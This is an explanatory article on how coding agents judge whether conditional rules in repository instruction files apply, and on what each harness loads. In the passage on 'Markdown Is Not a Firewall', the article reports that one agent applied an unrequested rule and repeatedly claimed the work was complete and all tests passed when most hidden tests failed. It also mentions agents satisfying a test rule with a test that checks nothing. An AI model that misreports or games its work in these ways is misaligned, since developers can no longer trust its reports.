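# How coding agents should interpret conditional instructions in repository files

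## Conditional instructions in repository files, and three ways to misread them

A coding agent is a program that carries out software tasks described in ordinary language, with little human help. It reads the project's code, edits files, runs commands and tests, and can submit the finished change for review. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI. Each combines a large language model, which chooses the next step, with a harness, the software that loads instructions, runs tools and manages the session.

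Many code repositories contain an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which developers tell coding agents how to work on the project. The file might give the command that runs the tests or name a folder that agents should leave alone. The harness gives the model this text at the start of every session, whatever the task.

Many instructions in repository files apply only in some situations. For example, "When you change the schema, regenerate the client" does not apply when an agent is fixing a typo in the manual. For each task, the agent therefore has to judge whether such a rule applies and what it requires.

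### Standing instructions and requests

A request comes from someone with a particular task in mind and expires when the task is done, whereas a standing instruction applies across sessions and tasks until someone changes it. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026), a study of rule files for the Cursor code editor, makes the same distinction between these files and "ephemeral, single-shot prompts".

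The difference matters because whoever writes a standing instruction does not know what the task will be. A developer who types "add a test" has just looked at the bug, but one who writes it into AGENTS.md has to imagine every future change to the project and word the instruction so that it applies only to the right ones. The wording will often fit some later task badly, and the developer may not be there to notice. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes single Codex runs of more than six hours, often while the staff were asleep. *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) attributes the spread of these files to this way of working, because developers who no longer watch each step cannot correct the agent as it goes and so write their rules down beforehand.

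Sharma points out that the model reads the instruction file as text alongside the task, the code and the output of its tools, and that nothing in the agent checks afterwards whether the model followed the rules. The file format also does little to help with conditions. According to the AGENTS.md website, a file in this format is ordinary Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) and has no required fields. It has no set place to state when a rule applies, so a developer puts the condition in the rule itself or in a heading above it, or leaves the reader to infer it from the file's folder.

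### How common the files are

Sharma counted 1.4 million AGENTS.md files in public GitHub repositories on November 27, 2026, excluding archived projects and copies of other repositories. In August 2025, the format's website reported "over 20k" results for the same search, so the number grew about 70-fold in fifteen months. This multiple is approximate because the website's figure was rounded and stayed unchanged until December. Of the 1.4 million files, 719,000 were at the top level of separate repositories, and the rest were in subfolders of larger projects. By then there were also 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files.

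Such totals include many small and personal projects. Sharma found an instruction file in 52 of the 100 repositories with the most stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), up from 47 two months earlier. The Linux kernel was one of the repositories that had newly added one. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked all 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars in thirteen programming languages and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the top level of 26.3% of them.

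*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures, with instruction files in 66.2% of its more popular repositories and 50.2% of its less popular ones. Higher figures are expected because the study drew its 1,000 repositories from a collection in which agents had already submitted changes, and it counted two more formats. The study also shows that one project can give different agents different rules. Of the more popular repositories with instruction files, 42.2% kept more than one format, and in a comparison of 386 pairs of corresponding sections, 16.1% diverged. In Dawarich, an application for recording location history, AGENTS.md named one program for checking JavaScript formatting and CLAUDE.md named another.

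### What developers write in them

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories and sorted the contents of a sample by hand into 16 types. Testing appeared in 75.9% of the sampled files, implementation details such as code style in 70.8%, system architecture in 68.1%, and security in only 14.8%. The files also tend to grow. A typical edit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every format. The paper takes the timing of the edits as a sign that developers add instructions when they run into new requirements. A rule written for one situation then stays in the file for every later task. OpenAI's engineers tried "one big AGENTS.md" and gave it up, partly because a giant file left less room for the task and the code.

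Jiang and Nam examined rule files in 401 repositories and found five themes. General guidelines appeared in 89% of repositories, project descriptions in 85% and conventions in 84%. Half had directives about the model's own behaviour, and half had examples. Some of the rules they reproduce are conditional. Three rules, on styling, animation and naming, appear under the line "When working in components directory". Another rule calls for a changelog entry when the user's request begins with "CHANGELOG:". An agent can check the first condition from a file's location and the second from the request.

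Zarzycki's census, which splits the files into 341,852 statements, is the best source for single statements. It treats a repository's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one instruction set, and 98.2% of these sets contain at least one rule. In 54.7% of sets, at least one rule depends on a moment in the workflow, such as before a commit (the step that records a change in the repository's history). In 53.7%, at least one rule has a stated exception. These percentages count instruction sets, so they show that conditional rules are widespread but not what share of all rules is conditional. Of the individual instructions, 74.0% come without a reason.

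Language models classified the statements in the census. Zarzycki classified 60 of them without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on whether a statement was a rule or a description in 82–83% of cases, excluding statements that only pointed to a command or document. He agreed with them on the subject area in half the cases or fewer, so the overall split between rules and descriptions is more reliable than the percentages for particular topics. Controlled studies have produced conflicting results on whether instruction files improve agents' results, but an agent given such a file must still work out what each rule requires.

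### The parts of a conditional rule

The AGENTS.md in OpenAI's repository for Codex had many conditional rules. Sharma reports that OpenAI deleted the file at the end of September 2026, but Tech Dev Notes' *AGENTS.md* is a copy from release 0.152.0. One rule began, "If you change ConfigToml or nested config types, run just write-config-schema". `ConfigToml` is the part of the code that defines Codex's settings. `just` is a tool that runs a project's named commands, and this command rebuilds the schema, a machine-readable description of which settings are valid.

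The first half of that sentence is the condition, which determines when the rule applies. The second half is the action. A rule also has a coverage, meaning the files, edits and moments it applies to once its condition holds. It may also have exceptions and a reason. Four rules from the Codex file divide into these parts as follows.

| Subject | Condition | Action | Coverage | Exception | Reason given |
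|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings schema | A change to `ConfigToml` or nested config types | Run `just write-config-schema` | The one schema file | None | None |
| Dependencies | A change to the project's Rust dependencies | Run `just bazel-lock-update` | The lockfile (the record of exact versions), in the same change | None | Automated checks look for an outdated lockfile |
| Test modules | Adding a new test module | Put its contents in a separate file | The new module only | None | A descriptive file name is easy to locate |
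| Field names | Work on one particular programming interface, named in a heading | Write names `likeThis` | Fields sent between programs | Settings data uses names `like_this`; other exceptions for compatibility | For settings data: to match the names in the settings file |

Researchers who turn rules into something a program can check have arrived at similar divisions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, write a rule as

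n = (r, s, c, e)

where r is the required behaviour, s the files it governs, c the condition that activates it and e any exception. Their worked example is "For new tests, use pytest" (pytest is a testing tool for the Python language). Here r is "use pytest", s is everything in the folder `tests/`, c is "when adding new tests", and e is empty. A version that required pytest for all existing tests would go beyond the statement, as He and colleagues point out, even if it quoted the statement accurately. The old tests sit in the governed folder too, and only the condition keeps the rule away from them.

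In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) divide a rule into two main parts, a precondition and a required behaviour. One of their rules comes from SymPy, a mathematics library: "Keep the first line 71 characters or less". The rule contains no "if" or "when", but it concerns commit messages, so it applies only when the agent makes a commit. Many rules that look unconditional also have a condition. In the Codex file, a long list of bare commands stood under the line "In the codex-rs folder where the rust code lives", and an agent that read one item on its own would have missed its condition.

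Conditions also differ in how much judgement they require. An agent can tell whether a change touches `ConfigToml` by looking at the change. Another Codex rule applied "Before finalizing a large change", but the rule didn't define "large". Some rules had further conditions nested inside them. For example, agents were to run the tests for the component they had changed. If those passed and the change affected certain shared components, they were then to run the complete set of tests, but only after asking the user.

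Neither formal scheme has a separate place for the reason behind a rule, and an agent can often decide whether a rule applies without knowing the reason. The reason becomes useful when the wording is unclear, or when an agent could follow the wording without achieving anything. In the dependency rule, an agent can see from the reason what would go wrong if it skipped the command. The schema rule gives no reason, so the agent has to work out that a description of the settings goes out of date when the settings change. About three in four instructions in Zarzycki's census give no reason, so agents often have to guess.

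### Over-application, omission and literalism

Comparing the situations a conditional rule covers with those in which an agent acts on it reveals two of the three ways to misread the rule. Over-application is acting on the rule when its condition does not hold, or beyond its coverage. Omission is failing to act on the rule when its condition holds. An agent that made neither mistake would act on the rule in exactly the situations it covers.

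Literalism does not show up in that comparison, because the rule applied and the agent acted on it. The agent followed the rule's wording in a way that defeated its purpose.

An agent applies a prohibition by holding back, so it commits an omission when it does the forbidden thing. It over-applies the rule when it refuses to do something the rule doesn't forbid.

Codex's developers seem to have expected agents to over-apply their rule on test modules. They added that it held only for new modules, and that agents should not move or rewrite existing ones "solely to follow this convention". If an agent adds one module and then relocates thirty old ones, the program may still work, but someone has to review thirty changes that nobody requested.

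He et al. document a case of omission in which they asked a model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, to extend a function in Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. The model's change included new tests and updated documentation, and it passed all 171 functional checks. But it lacked an entry in the changelog, the project's list of changes, which Jinja's contribution guide requires with code changes. The task description did not mention this requirement, so the model may never have seen it. An omission can happen because a model didn't find a rule or because it misread the rule, and the finished code looks the same either way.

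The Codex file required an integration test, which runs several parts of the program together, for features that changed the agent's logic. An agent that read this rule too literally could comply by adding a test that starts the program and checks nothing. Among files with rules on writing tests, Zarzycki found that 8.1% prohibit trivial tests and 4.9% prohibit skipping, weakening or deleting tests. Those figures reflect what developers worry about, which may not match how often agents do it.

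An agent inclined to act on whatever it reads has more chances to go wrong when more of the rules don't apply to its task. Dang and colleagues extracted 823 mandatory rules from the contributor documentation of 12 projects and wrote a small program for each rule to check whether the agent satisfied it, violated it, or never triggered it. Across 500 tasks based on real bug reports, an average of 24.4% of rules were triggered with one harness and 24.9% with another, so roughly three in four didn't apply to the task at hand. Other kinds of task would trigger other rules, and an instruction file may be more selective than a project's whole documentation.

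*Harness-IF* (2026), another test of how coding agents follow instructions, also allows a verdict of "not applicable" and counts conditional logic as one of its seven families of rules. The third verdict keeps an agent from losing marks over a rule that did not apply. In Dang and colleagues' scheme, it also hides over-application, because an agent that acts on an untriggered rule gets the same result as one that rightly ignores it. A high compliance score is therefore evidence against omission but leaves over-application largely unmeasured. Pressing an agent to follow every rule may prevent some omissions but cause more over-application.

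### An example repository with five rules

An invented repository makes it possible to follow one set of rules through different tasks. It holds a web service written in Python. The folder `api/schema/` defines the data that the service exchanges with other programs. The command `make gen` produces code from those definitions and writes it to the folder `generated/`. The AGENTS.md at the top level contains five rules:

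- **R1:** When you change `api/schema/`, run `make gen` and commit the output.
- **R2:** When you add an endpoint, add an integration test.
- **R3:** In new code use logging, not print.
- **R4:** Before a release, update the changelog.
- **R5:** Do not edit `generated/`.

In R2, an endpoint is an address where the service answers requests from other programs. In R3, `print` writes text to the screen, while logging records messages that developers can filter and search later.

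The conditions differ in kind. R1 depends on where a change is made, and R2 on what type of change it is. R4 depends on a point in the project's life that may come weeks after the work that belongs in the changelog. R3 is limited only by the word "new". R5 has no written condition and applies whenever an agent is about to change something in one folder. None of the five includes a stated exception or a reason.

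Three tasks arrive in separate sessions, each as a one-line request that mentions none of the rules:

- **Task A:** Fix a typo in the docs.
- **Task B:** Rename a field in the schema.
- **Task C:** Fix a bug in an old module that is full of `print` calls.

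## Finding which instructions are in force for the files being changed

Before an agent judges a rule's condition, the harness must have loaded the rule into the model's context, and the file that contains the rule must cover the part of the repository that the agent is changing. Both are easy to establish in the example repository because its only instruction file is at the top level, where harnesses look first, and covers everything below.

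It is harder to tell which instructions apply in larger projects. Almost half of the AGENTS.md files in Sharma's count were in subfolders, where each one adds rules for its own part of a project. An agent working in a subfolder can miss a rule that the harness didn't load, or follow one that belongs to a different folder.

### What an instruction file covers

OpenAI explained where AGENTS.md files apply in a passage added to Codex's prompt by the change *prompt to read AGENTS.md files (#3122)*. Each AGENTS.md file covers the folder that contains it and all folders below it. The agent must obey every AGENTS.md file that covers a file it touches "in the final patch". Rules on style, structure and naming apply only to code in the covered folders, unless the AGENTS.md file specifies otherwise. The passage also ranks AGENTS.md files that contradict each other.

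The words "in the final patch" mean that the instructions in force depend on which files the agent changes. An agent may open a dozen payments files to learn how the code works, but the payments team's rules apply only if the final patch includes a payments file.

For a changed file f, let C(f) be the instruction files in all the folders on the path from the repository's root down to f. If the change consists of the files f₁ to fₙ, and the harness has loaded the set L, the agent still has to find

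(C(f₁) ∪ … ∪ C(fₙ)) \ L

These are the files that cover part of the change but whose text the model does not have. L can also contain files that cover nothing in the change, and the model may wrongly apply their rules. Pooling the rules does not help either, because a rule that appears only in C(f₁) does not govern the edit to f₂.

Codex probably no longer gives its models this explanation by default. In January 2026, OpenAI put a reworded version into a separate message. *Add hierarchical agent prompt (#8996)* shows that Codex sent this message only if the user turned on an experimental feature, which was off by default. Codex's documentation soon listed the feature as `child_agents_md`. The original passage also told the agent to check for more AGENTS.md files when working in a subdirectory of its working directory or outside it. The reworded message omits this instruction, so the agent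 has to infer that it must look for the files in order to comply with them. Codex's base prompt for GPT-5.5, a later model, contains neither version. With default settings, Codex may therefore load instruction files without telling the model what each one governs.

The rule is still a sound default, because other products treat a file's location similarly. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) describes nested files as applying to specific parts of a project. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Agents.md isolated within a subdirectory is applied to root?* explains that a nested AGENTS.md works like a rule with an unwritten path pattern that matches everything below its folder.

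### What each harness loads, and when

Harnesses mostly find instruction files by name and location. *Harness Engineering: Anatomy, Architecture, and Evolution of Coding Agents* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses, including Codex and a circulated snapshot of Claude Code. They used exact methods, such as text search, path patterns and automatic discovery of Markdown files, and none searched code by similarity of meaning. A developer can therefore usually work out from the folder layout which files will load, whatever the task.

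Codex loads instruction files only at the start of a run. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it reads a personal file from the user's Codex folder and then goes from the project's root down to the working directory, the folder in which the session starts. It does not look below the working directory. It takes at most one file from each folder, trying `AGENTS.override.md` first, then `AGENTS.md`, then any alternative file names from the user's settings. It joins the files in the order it reads them and stops adding them when the total reaches 32 KiB, a limit the user can raise. Codex then passes these instructions to the model in a message with the user's role, ahead of the request itself (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

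According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the working directory and every folder above it at launch. It loads a CLAUDE.md below the working directory once the agent reads, writes or edits another file in the same folder. Developers can also keep rules in `.claude/rules/`. Rules without path patterns load at launch, and rules with path patterns load when the agent handles a matching file.

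A skill is a folder of instructions for a procedure, such as a release checklist. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) explains that the model gets only the skill's name and description at first. The rest loads when the user calls the skill or the model matches it to the task. If the model wrongly decides that the description doesn't fit the task, the instructions don't load unless the user calls the skill.

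Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md directly in version 2.1.277, released on September 18, 2026. By default, it does so only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above. The developer suwa_nobu tested this the next day by putting a different passphrase in each file and asking the model to list them all. The tools for reading files were switched off, so the model could report only what the harness had loaded. Adding a CLAUDE.local.md, which developers use for private notes, stopped the team's AGENTS.md from loading, but a personal CLAUDE.md in the user's home folder did not. AGENTS.md also failed to load in the first session with a fresh configuration, then loaded in the next three, so a single test could have suggested that the feature didn't work. Anthropic now documents that this first-session failure happens in some cases after an upgrade.

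GitHub Copilot is several products with different loading rules. The command-line version searches the repository root, the working directory and the folders between them. According to GitHub, it also searches the folders on the path to any file it is working on, so it can pick up nested files that Codex would miss. Files ending in `.instructions.md` can list the paths they apply to. Copilot's cloud agent also reads AGENTS.md, but GitHub does not list AGENTS.md among the formats supported by the website version of Copilot Chat. GitHub also says that Copilot's code review takes its instructions from the branch a change would merge into, so a review does not apply a rule that the same change introduces.

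Cursor can load a project rule in every session, when a matching file is in context, when the model finds the rule's description relevant, or when the user mentions the rule by name. According to Cursor's *Rules*, a nested AGENTS.md applies when the agent works in its folder or below, along with any AGENTS.md files in the folders above. Cursor also reads CLAUDE.md and applies it to every conversation.

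The same model can therefore receive different rules for the same task, depending on which product runs it. Microsoft's *Use custom instructions in VS Code* says that choosing a Claude model in a Copilot session does not switch the session to the Claude harness, so the same instruction files load.

### How loading fails

An agent can miss instructions if its session starts in the wrong directory. If a developer starts Codex at the root and asks for a fix in `services/payments/`, the model gets the root instruction file but nothing from the payments team. Moving to that folder later doesn't help because, as Bolin explains, Codex adds a message with the new location but builds the chain of instruction files only once per run. Microsoft notes that opening a payments file in the editor has no effect either. Claude Code handles a start at the root better because it loads instruction files from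 lower folders as it reaches them. But it looks only above and below the working directory, so a session started in `services/payments/` would miss a CLAUDE.md in `services/search/`. Instructions can also change during a session. Before each step, the OpenCode harness compares the instruction files with what it last sent the model and tells the model about any difference.

Loading on demand can deliver instructions too late, or not at all, when the agent creates a file in a folder where it has not yet read anything. Claude Code loads the folder's CLAUDE.md when the agent writes the new file, but by then the model has already composed the contents and can apply the rules only by revising the file. A nested AGENTS.md may never load if the agent only creates files there, because the only trigger Anthropic names for it is opening a file in the folder with the Read tool. Reading an existing file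 in the folder first avoids both problems, and a careful agent would do that anyway to see how the neighbouring code looks.

Rules can also disappear during a long session. When a conversation nears the most the model can take in at once, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter version. Claude Code then rereads the root CLAUDE.md from disk, but nested CLAUDE.md files and path-scoped rules don't return until the agent touches a file they cover. The table in Anthropic's post lists rules as surviving compaction, but the text below it limits this to rules without path patterns. Skills the agent has used return up to a shared size limit, and the oldest are dropped first.

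The loss matters most for rules about the end of a task. Suppose a nested file requires a special test command before a commit, and the harness compacts the conversation after the last edit. The agent can then run the tests and commit without opening another file in that folder, so nothing reloads the rule when it applies. In Codex, compaction may also drop the text of a nested AGENTS.md that the agent opened itself, because that text is ordinary tool output in the history.

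Size limits can keep rules from reaching an agent even when it makes no mistake. Codex adds files from the root down, so a large root file can use up the 32 KiB limit and leave out the files closest to the work, which are usually the most specific. Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md in full at launch if it is no larger than 4 MiB. Files that load on demand have a lower limit of 40,000 characters for a model with a 200,000-token context window. If a file exceeds that limit, the model gets the start of it and a note to read the rest, so it sees the later rules only if it follows the note.

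A mistake in a rule file's header or name can make the rule load when it shouldn't or keep it from loading when it should. If Claude Code cannot parse the header, it ignores the path patterns and loads the rule in every session. If one pattern contains a stray square bracket, that pattern matches nothing and the rule may never load. Cursor ignores files in `.cursor/rules` that end in `.md` instead of the required `.mdc`.

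Sometimes the harness does not work as documented. ezhsergei (2025) reported that Cursor loaded only the root AGENTS.md when an agent edited a file deep in the repository. The evidence was the agent's own account of what it had in context, which is weaker than a passphrase test because a model can misreport its context. *AGENTS.md not read in worktree agents* (2026) describes a Cursor user's finding that the file did not load in a worktree, a second working copy of the same repository. The reply confirmed that this was a known bug.

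The opposite failure occurred in the Cursor thread about nested files. A user asked the agent to search the repository for coding guidelines and review some changes against them. The agent found an AGENTS.md in a subdirectory and applied it to work outside that subdirectory. Cursor's automatic loading didn't cause the error, because the agent had fetched the file itself.

### What to look up before the first edit in a directory

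An agent cannot count on the harness to supply every file that covers a change, but it can search for the files that exist. Before it first edits or creates something in a directory, it should:

1. List the folders that the change will affect, including any that a command will write to. In the example repository, `make gen` writes to `generated/`.
2. Look for instruction files in each of those folders and in every folder above it, up to the repository's root. In Claude Code, it should also compare the planned file paths with the patterns in `.claude/rules/`.
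3. Open the files whose text it doesn't already have, and read to the end of any that the harness cut short.
4. Keep track of which folder each rule came from.

The agent should repeat this when the work spreads to a new folder, and after compaction it should reopen the files for folders where it still has work to do. Each time, it only has to search for file names once and read a few short files. It should not read every instruction file in the repository as a precaution, since each extra file is another chance to apply a rule outside its folder.

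Developers can check which instruction files an agent has loaded. Codex will list its active instruction files on request, and developers can check its session logs afterwards. In Claude Code, `/context` shows what loaded at launch. Nested files don't appear there, but the terminal prints a line when one loads, and an `InstructionsLoaded` hook can record when and why each file loaded. If a file did load and the agent still ignores a rule in it, Anthropic advises looking at the wording.

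### One change in two services

A sample repository in OpenAI's documentation shows how much the harnesses can differ. The root AGENTS.md has an instruction to run `npm run lint` before opening a pull request. The folder `services/payments/` has both an AGENTS.md and an AGENTS.override.md, which requires `make test-payments` instead of `npm test`. The folder `services/search/` has its own AGENTS.md.

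OpenAI does not give the contents of the other two files. Suppose the older payments file still has an instruction to run `npm test`, and the search file has the rule "When you rename an indexed field, run `make reindex`". There is no CLAUDE.md anywhere. A developer asks an agent to rename `customer_id` to `account_id` in both services.

| Harness | Session starts in | Loads at the start | Loads during the work | Does not load |
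|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Root | Root file | Nothing | Payments override, search file |
| Codex | `services/payments/` | Root file, payments override | Nothing | Search file |
| Claude Code | Root | Root file | Older payments file and search file, each after the agent reads a file in that folder | Payments override |
| Claude Code | `services/payments/` | Root file, older payments file | Nothing | Payments override, search file |
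| Copilot's command-line version, or Cursor | Root | Root file | Older payments file and search file, as the agent works in each folder | Payments override |

None of the five sessions loads everything it needs. The override file is a Codex convention. Claude Code does not read such files, and neither GitHub nor Cursor lists them among its supported formats. In those harnesses, the agent receives the payments file that the team had already replaced and would run `npm test`. The team could avoid this by editing the AGENTS.md directly and deleting the override.

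Suppose the developer starts Codex at the root. Before its first edit, the agent searches for instruction files on the paths to both services. It opens the payments override and the search file but skips the older payments file, because Codex's own loading rules would skip it too. It then renames the field in both services.

The agent runs `make test-payments` for the payments edit. That command doesn't apply to the search service, so the agent runs whatever tests the search code has. For the search edit, it also checks whether `customer_id` is an indexed field and, if so, runs `make reindex`. The root file covers both edits, so the agent runs `npm run lint` once before it opens the pull request.

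## Deciding whether the task meets a rule's condition

Most rules in the instruction files that cover a change probably don't apply to the task. The agent should check whether each rule's condition holds, not just whether the rule is relevant, because a rule can share a topic with the task without applying to it. For example, a request to rename a schema field and a rule about new endpoints both concern the service's interface, but the rule doesn't apply because renaming a field adds no endpoint.

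Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, compared selecting rules by whether their condition is met with selecting them by relevance. They split Wikipedia's policy on neutral writing into 119 rules, each with a condition and an action, and had a model correct 107 sentences that editors had flagged as biased. Before each correction, a model went through the rules one at a time and picked the ones to use. When it selected by condition, it picked about 22 rules per sentence, and 68.2% of the corrections fixed the problem. When it selected by relevance, it picked about 34 rules, and 63.6% of the corrections fixed the problem, practically the same as with all the rules in the prompt.

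The gap is about five sentences, so its size is uncertain. It also nearly disappeared on programming problems where the rules came from Python's style guide. A style checker gave the code 9.36 out of 10 when the model used only the rules it picked and 9.32 when it used all of them. The narrower question probably helps most when a rule's topic is a poor indicator of whether the rule applies.

### What makes a condition true

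An agent can settle some conditions by looking at a list of changed files, while others depend on facts outside the repository.

| What makes the condition true | Example | Where the agent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| A path | "When you change `api/schema/`" (R1) | The list of changed files |
| A kind of edit | "When you add an endpoint" (R2) | The code, by reading what the change does |
| An event in the workflow | "Before you commit, run the formatter" | The command it is about to run |
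| A phase of the project | "Before a release" (R4) | The request, the branch name, the version number or the maintainers |
| The agent's role | "When reviewing, do not change files" | The request, or instructions from the harness |

Conditions based on file paths are the easiest to check because a program can do it, so harnesses can load path-scoped rules without involving the model. Conditions based on the kind of edit take judgement. For example, people could disagree about whether moving an existing endpoint to a new address counts as adding one. A rule can also combine types of condition, as in "For new tests, use pytest", the rule that He and colleagues analysed, which depends on both a folder and a kind of edit.

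The code may not show what phase a project is in. An agent fixing a bug often cannot tell whether the next release is tomorrow or in two months. It should assume that no release is under way unless it finds some sign of one in the request or the repository.

Sarajčić (2026), in *I don't want AGENTS.md*, rejects shared instruction files altogether because the rules an agent needs depend on its role. Sarajčić argues that a planning agent should question the request, an implementing agent should build to the agreed requirements, and a reviewing agent should look for what the implementer missed. An instruction to stay read-only suits the reviewer but stops the implementer from working. If developers put all the exceptions into one file, every agent has to work out which paragraphs apply to it. Sarajčić's tool, Kogen, gives each role its own instructions.

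He is right about rules on how to behave in a role. When a harness starts a reviewing agent, the role is already set, so the harness can supply the reviewer's instructions to that agent alone, and other agents don't have to decide whether those instructions apply to them. His argument is weaker for rules about the project itself. A reviewer needs R1 as much as the builder does, because without it the reviewer may not notice that someone changed the schema without running `make gen`. The condition is the same for both agents, but the reviewer reports the missing output instead of producing it.

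If a team keeps one file for all roles, the agent has to take its role from the request. "Review this change" makes the agent a reviewer, even if it was writing code an hour earlier.

### Conditions that become true during the task

Suppose the bug in Task C comes from a wrong field type in `api/schema/`. R1's condition was false when the session began, so an agent that checked the rules only at the start would have set R1 aside. The condition becomes true when the agent edits the schema. If the agent undoes that edit, the condition becomes false again and R1 no longer requires new output, though the agent should check that `generated/` is back in its earlier state.

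*TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns users' corrections of a coding agent into stored rules, decides in two steps whether a rule applies. Each time the user sends a message, it uses the rules' scopes and conditions to select those that apply to the response as a whole. A checker then follows the agent's work and can mark a selected rule "not applicable" at the current stage, which doesn't by itself block the agent or force a revision. An agent without such a system can do something similar by keeping a list of rules that don't apply yet but might later.

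Going through that list at every step would waste time. Four fixed points should catch most changes:

1. Before the first edit in a folder, the agent checks the rules with path conditions.
2. When it creates a file, it checks the rules on new modules, tests and endpoints.
3. When it adds or updates a dependency, it checks the rules on lockfiles, licences and approval.
4. Before a commit, it compares the complete change with every rule still on the list, and then checks the rules about commits themselves.

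The check before the commit is the most reliable, because the agent can read its changes instead of predicting them. But this check comes too late for a rule such as "ask before adding a dependency", so the earlier checks are still necessary.

### Wording that hides or blurs the condition

A condition can appear above the rule it applies to, as it did with the list of commands in the Codex file, so the agent should also read the headings and introductory lines above each rule. A heading that names a place or an occasion, such as "Releasing", usually states a condition, while one that names a topic, such as "Code style", usually just groups the rules. Some developers wrap conditional rules in tags to show where they start and end.

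Rules that say "always" or "never" also have an unstated condition. *Conditional Strengthening* (von Fintel, 2001) treats "if p, q" as a claim that all relevant p-situations are q-situations, where the context determines which situations are relevant. "Always" works much the same way. It rules out exceptions among the relevant situations, but the reader still has to work out which those are. "Always add a test" in the instruction file of a web service presumably concerns changes to what the service does, so an agent that fixes a typo in the manual can ignore it.

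*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) shows how much an unstated limit can matter. The study's rules file included an unconditional instruction to add idempotency keys, which are labels that let a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The tasks did not call for these keys, and the file also included an instruction to do exactly what the task asked. Three of the four agents kept to the task. The fourth, Codex's command-line version, followed the rule about keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. A team that wanted the keys everywhere would have judged the agents differently, but the agents could not tell from the instruction whether this team did.

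Vague terms also cause problems. A rule that begins "For API changes" might cover every function that other code can call, or only the addresses that outside programs use. Vague conditions seem to make models apply rules too often. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues turned the labour agreement of the NBA, the American basketball league, into 195 rules. One step in their method replaces conditions such as "when the contract is sufficiently large" with ones that a reader can test. Without that step, the model matched an average of 34 rules to each problem instead of 14, and its accuracy fell from 35.9% to 29.2%. The step also makes vague actions concrete, so vague conditions may not explain the whole drop.

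An agent can often find out what a team means by "API change". If the rule calls for a note in the upgrade guide, the guide's history shows which past changes got one. An automated check may also contain a definition, such as a list of the files that make up the published interface.

A written exception is a second condition, and models can misjudge it in either direction. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested how models adapt to context and included exceptions for particular professional situations. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, the model followed the default rule even though a documented exception applied, and in 1.3% it invoked an exception whose conditions were not met.

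### Hearing "if" as "only if"

In logic, "if p, q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it leaves open what happens when p is false. But people who hear "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" usually conclude that they won't get the money unless they mow, which the sentence doesn't strictly mean. In 1971, Geis and Zwicky described this habit of adding "if not p, not q" and called it conditional perfection.

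Von Fintel doubts that the habit is as general as they thought. An aunt who promises a pupil five dollars for a B in history would presumably also pay for an A. Mowing the lawn could be the first of several ways to earn the money. In his view, most conditionals convey only that q does not hold unconditionally, so the listener has to do something to get the five dollars. People infer the full "only if" when they expect a complete list of conditions, as with a sign that allows people to take a seat if they are disabled or older than 70.

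Cariani and Rips, in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, tested this explanation in a series of experiments, with mostly negative results. So it is still unclear what makes people hear "if" as "only if". Context clearly plays a part, since an offer of five dollars for tidying a room, made just before the offer for mowing, seems to block the inference. Earlier studies that they review found that people draw it more from promises and threats than from ordinary statements.

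The weaker reading is usually right for an agent. R2 requires an integration test when the agent adds an endpoint. An agent that read this as "only if" would leave out integration tests for every other change, including a bug fix that badly needs one. R2 does imply that the team doesn't want such a test with every change. When a change adds no endpoint, the agent has to rely on the remaining rules and ordinary good practice.

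In a permission, however, the agent should read "if" as "only if". The rule "You may push directly to the main branch if the change touches only `docs/`" would be pointless if the agent could push other changes directly to main too. Lawyers similarly draw conclusions from the cases that a statute leaves out.

Developers can't count on a model to read "if" literally, or to read it as "only if". In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to 313 people and 25 models in four languages. In one, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. Did Paul get the money? On questions of this kind, people gave the "only if" answer more than 88% of the time, while twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, took "if" literally.

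Eight other models read every conditional as "only if", even "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where the pizza doesn't depend on John's hunger. The tests took place in October and November 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The test sentences were also everyday remarks, not instructions. The literal reading counted as a mistake in this test, but it is the better one for a rule like R2.

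### How models judge a condition

Even when a rule is clearly worded, a model has to judge whether the condition holds and then choose the matching action. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) looked for these two steps inside three small open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. Each prompt contained the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples and a new number. The researchers translated the rule into five other languages but kept the English answer words.

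They used activation patching, which meant running a model on two prompts, copying its internal state at one layer from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changed. With a single rule, this could not separate judging the condition from choosing the word, because a true condition always goes with "dog". So they added prompts with the answers swapped, where a true condition goes with "cat". When the state from a swapped prompt with a true condition is copied into a run with the original rule, the answer is "dog" if the layer holds the verdict "true", and "cat" if it holds the chosen word.

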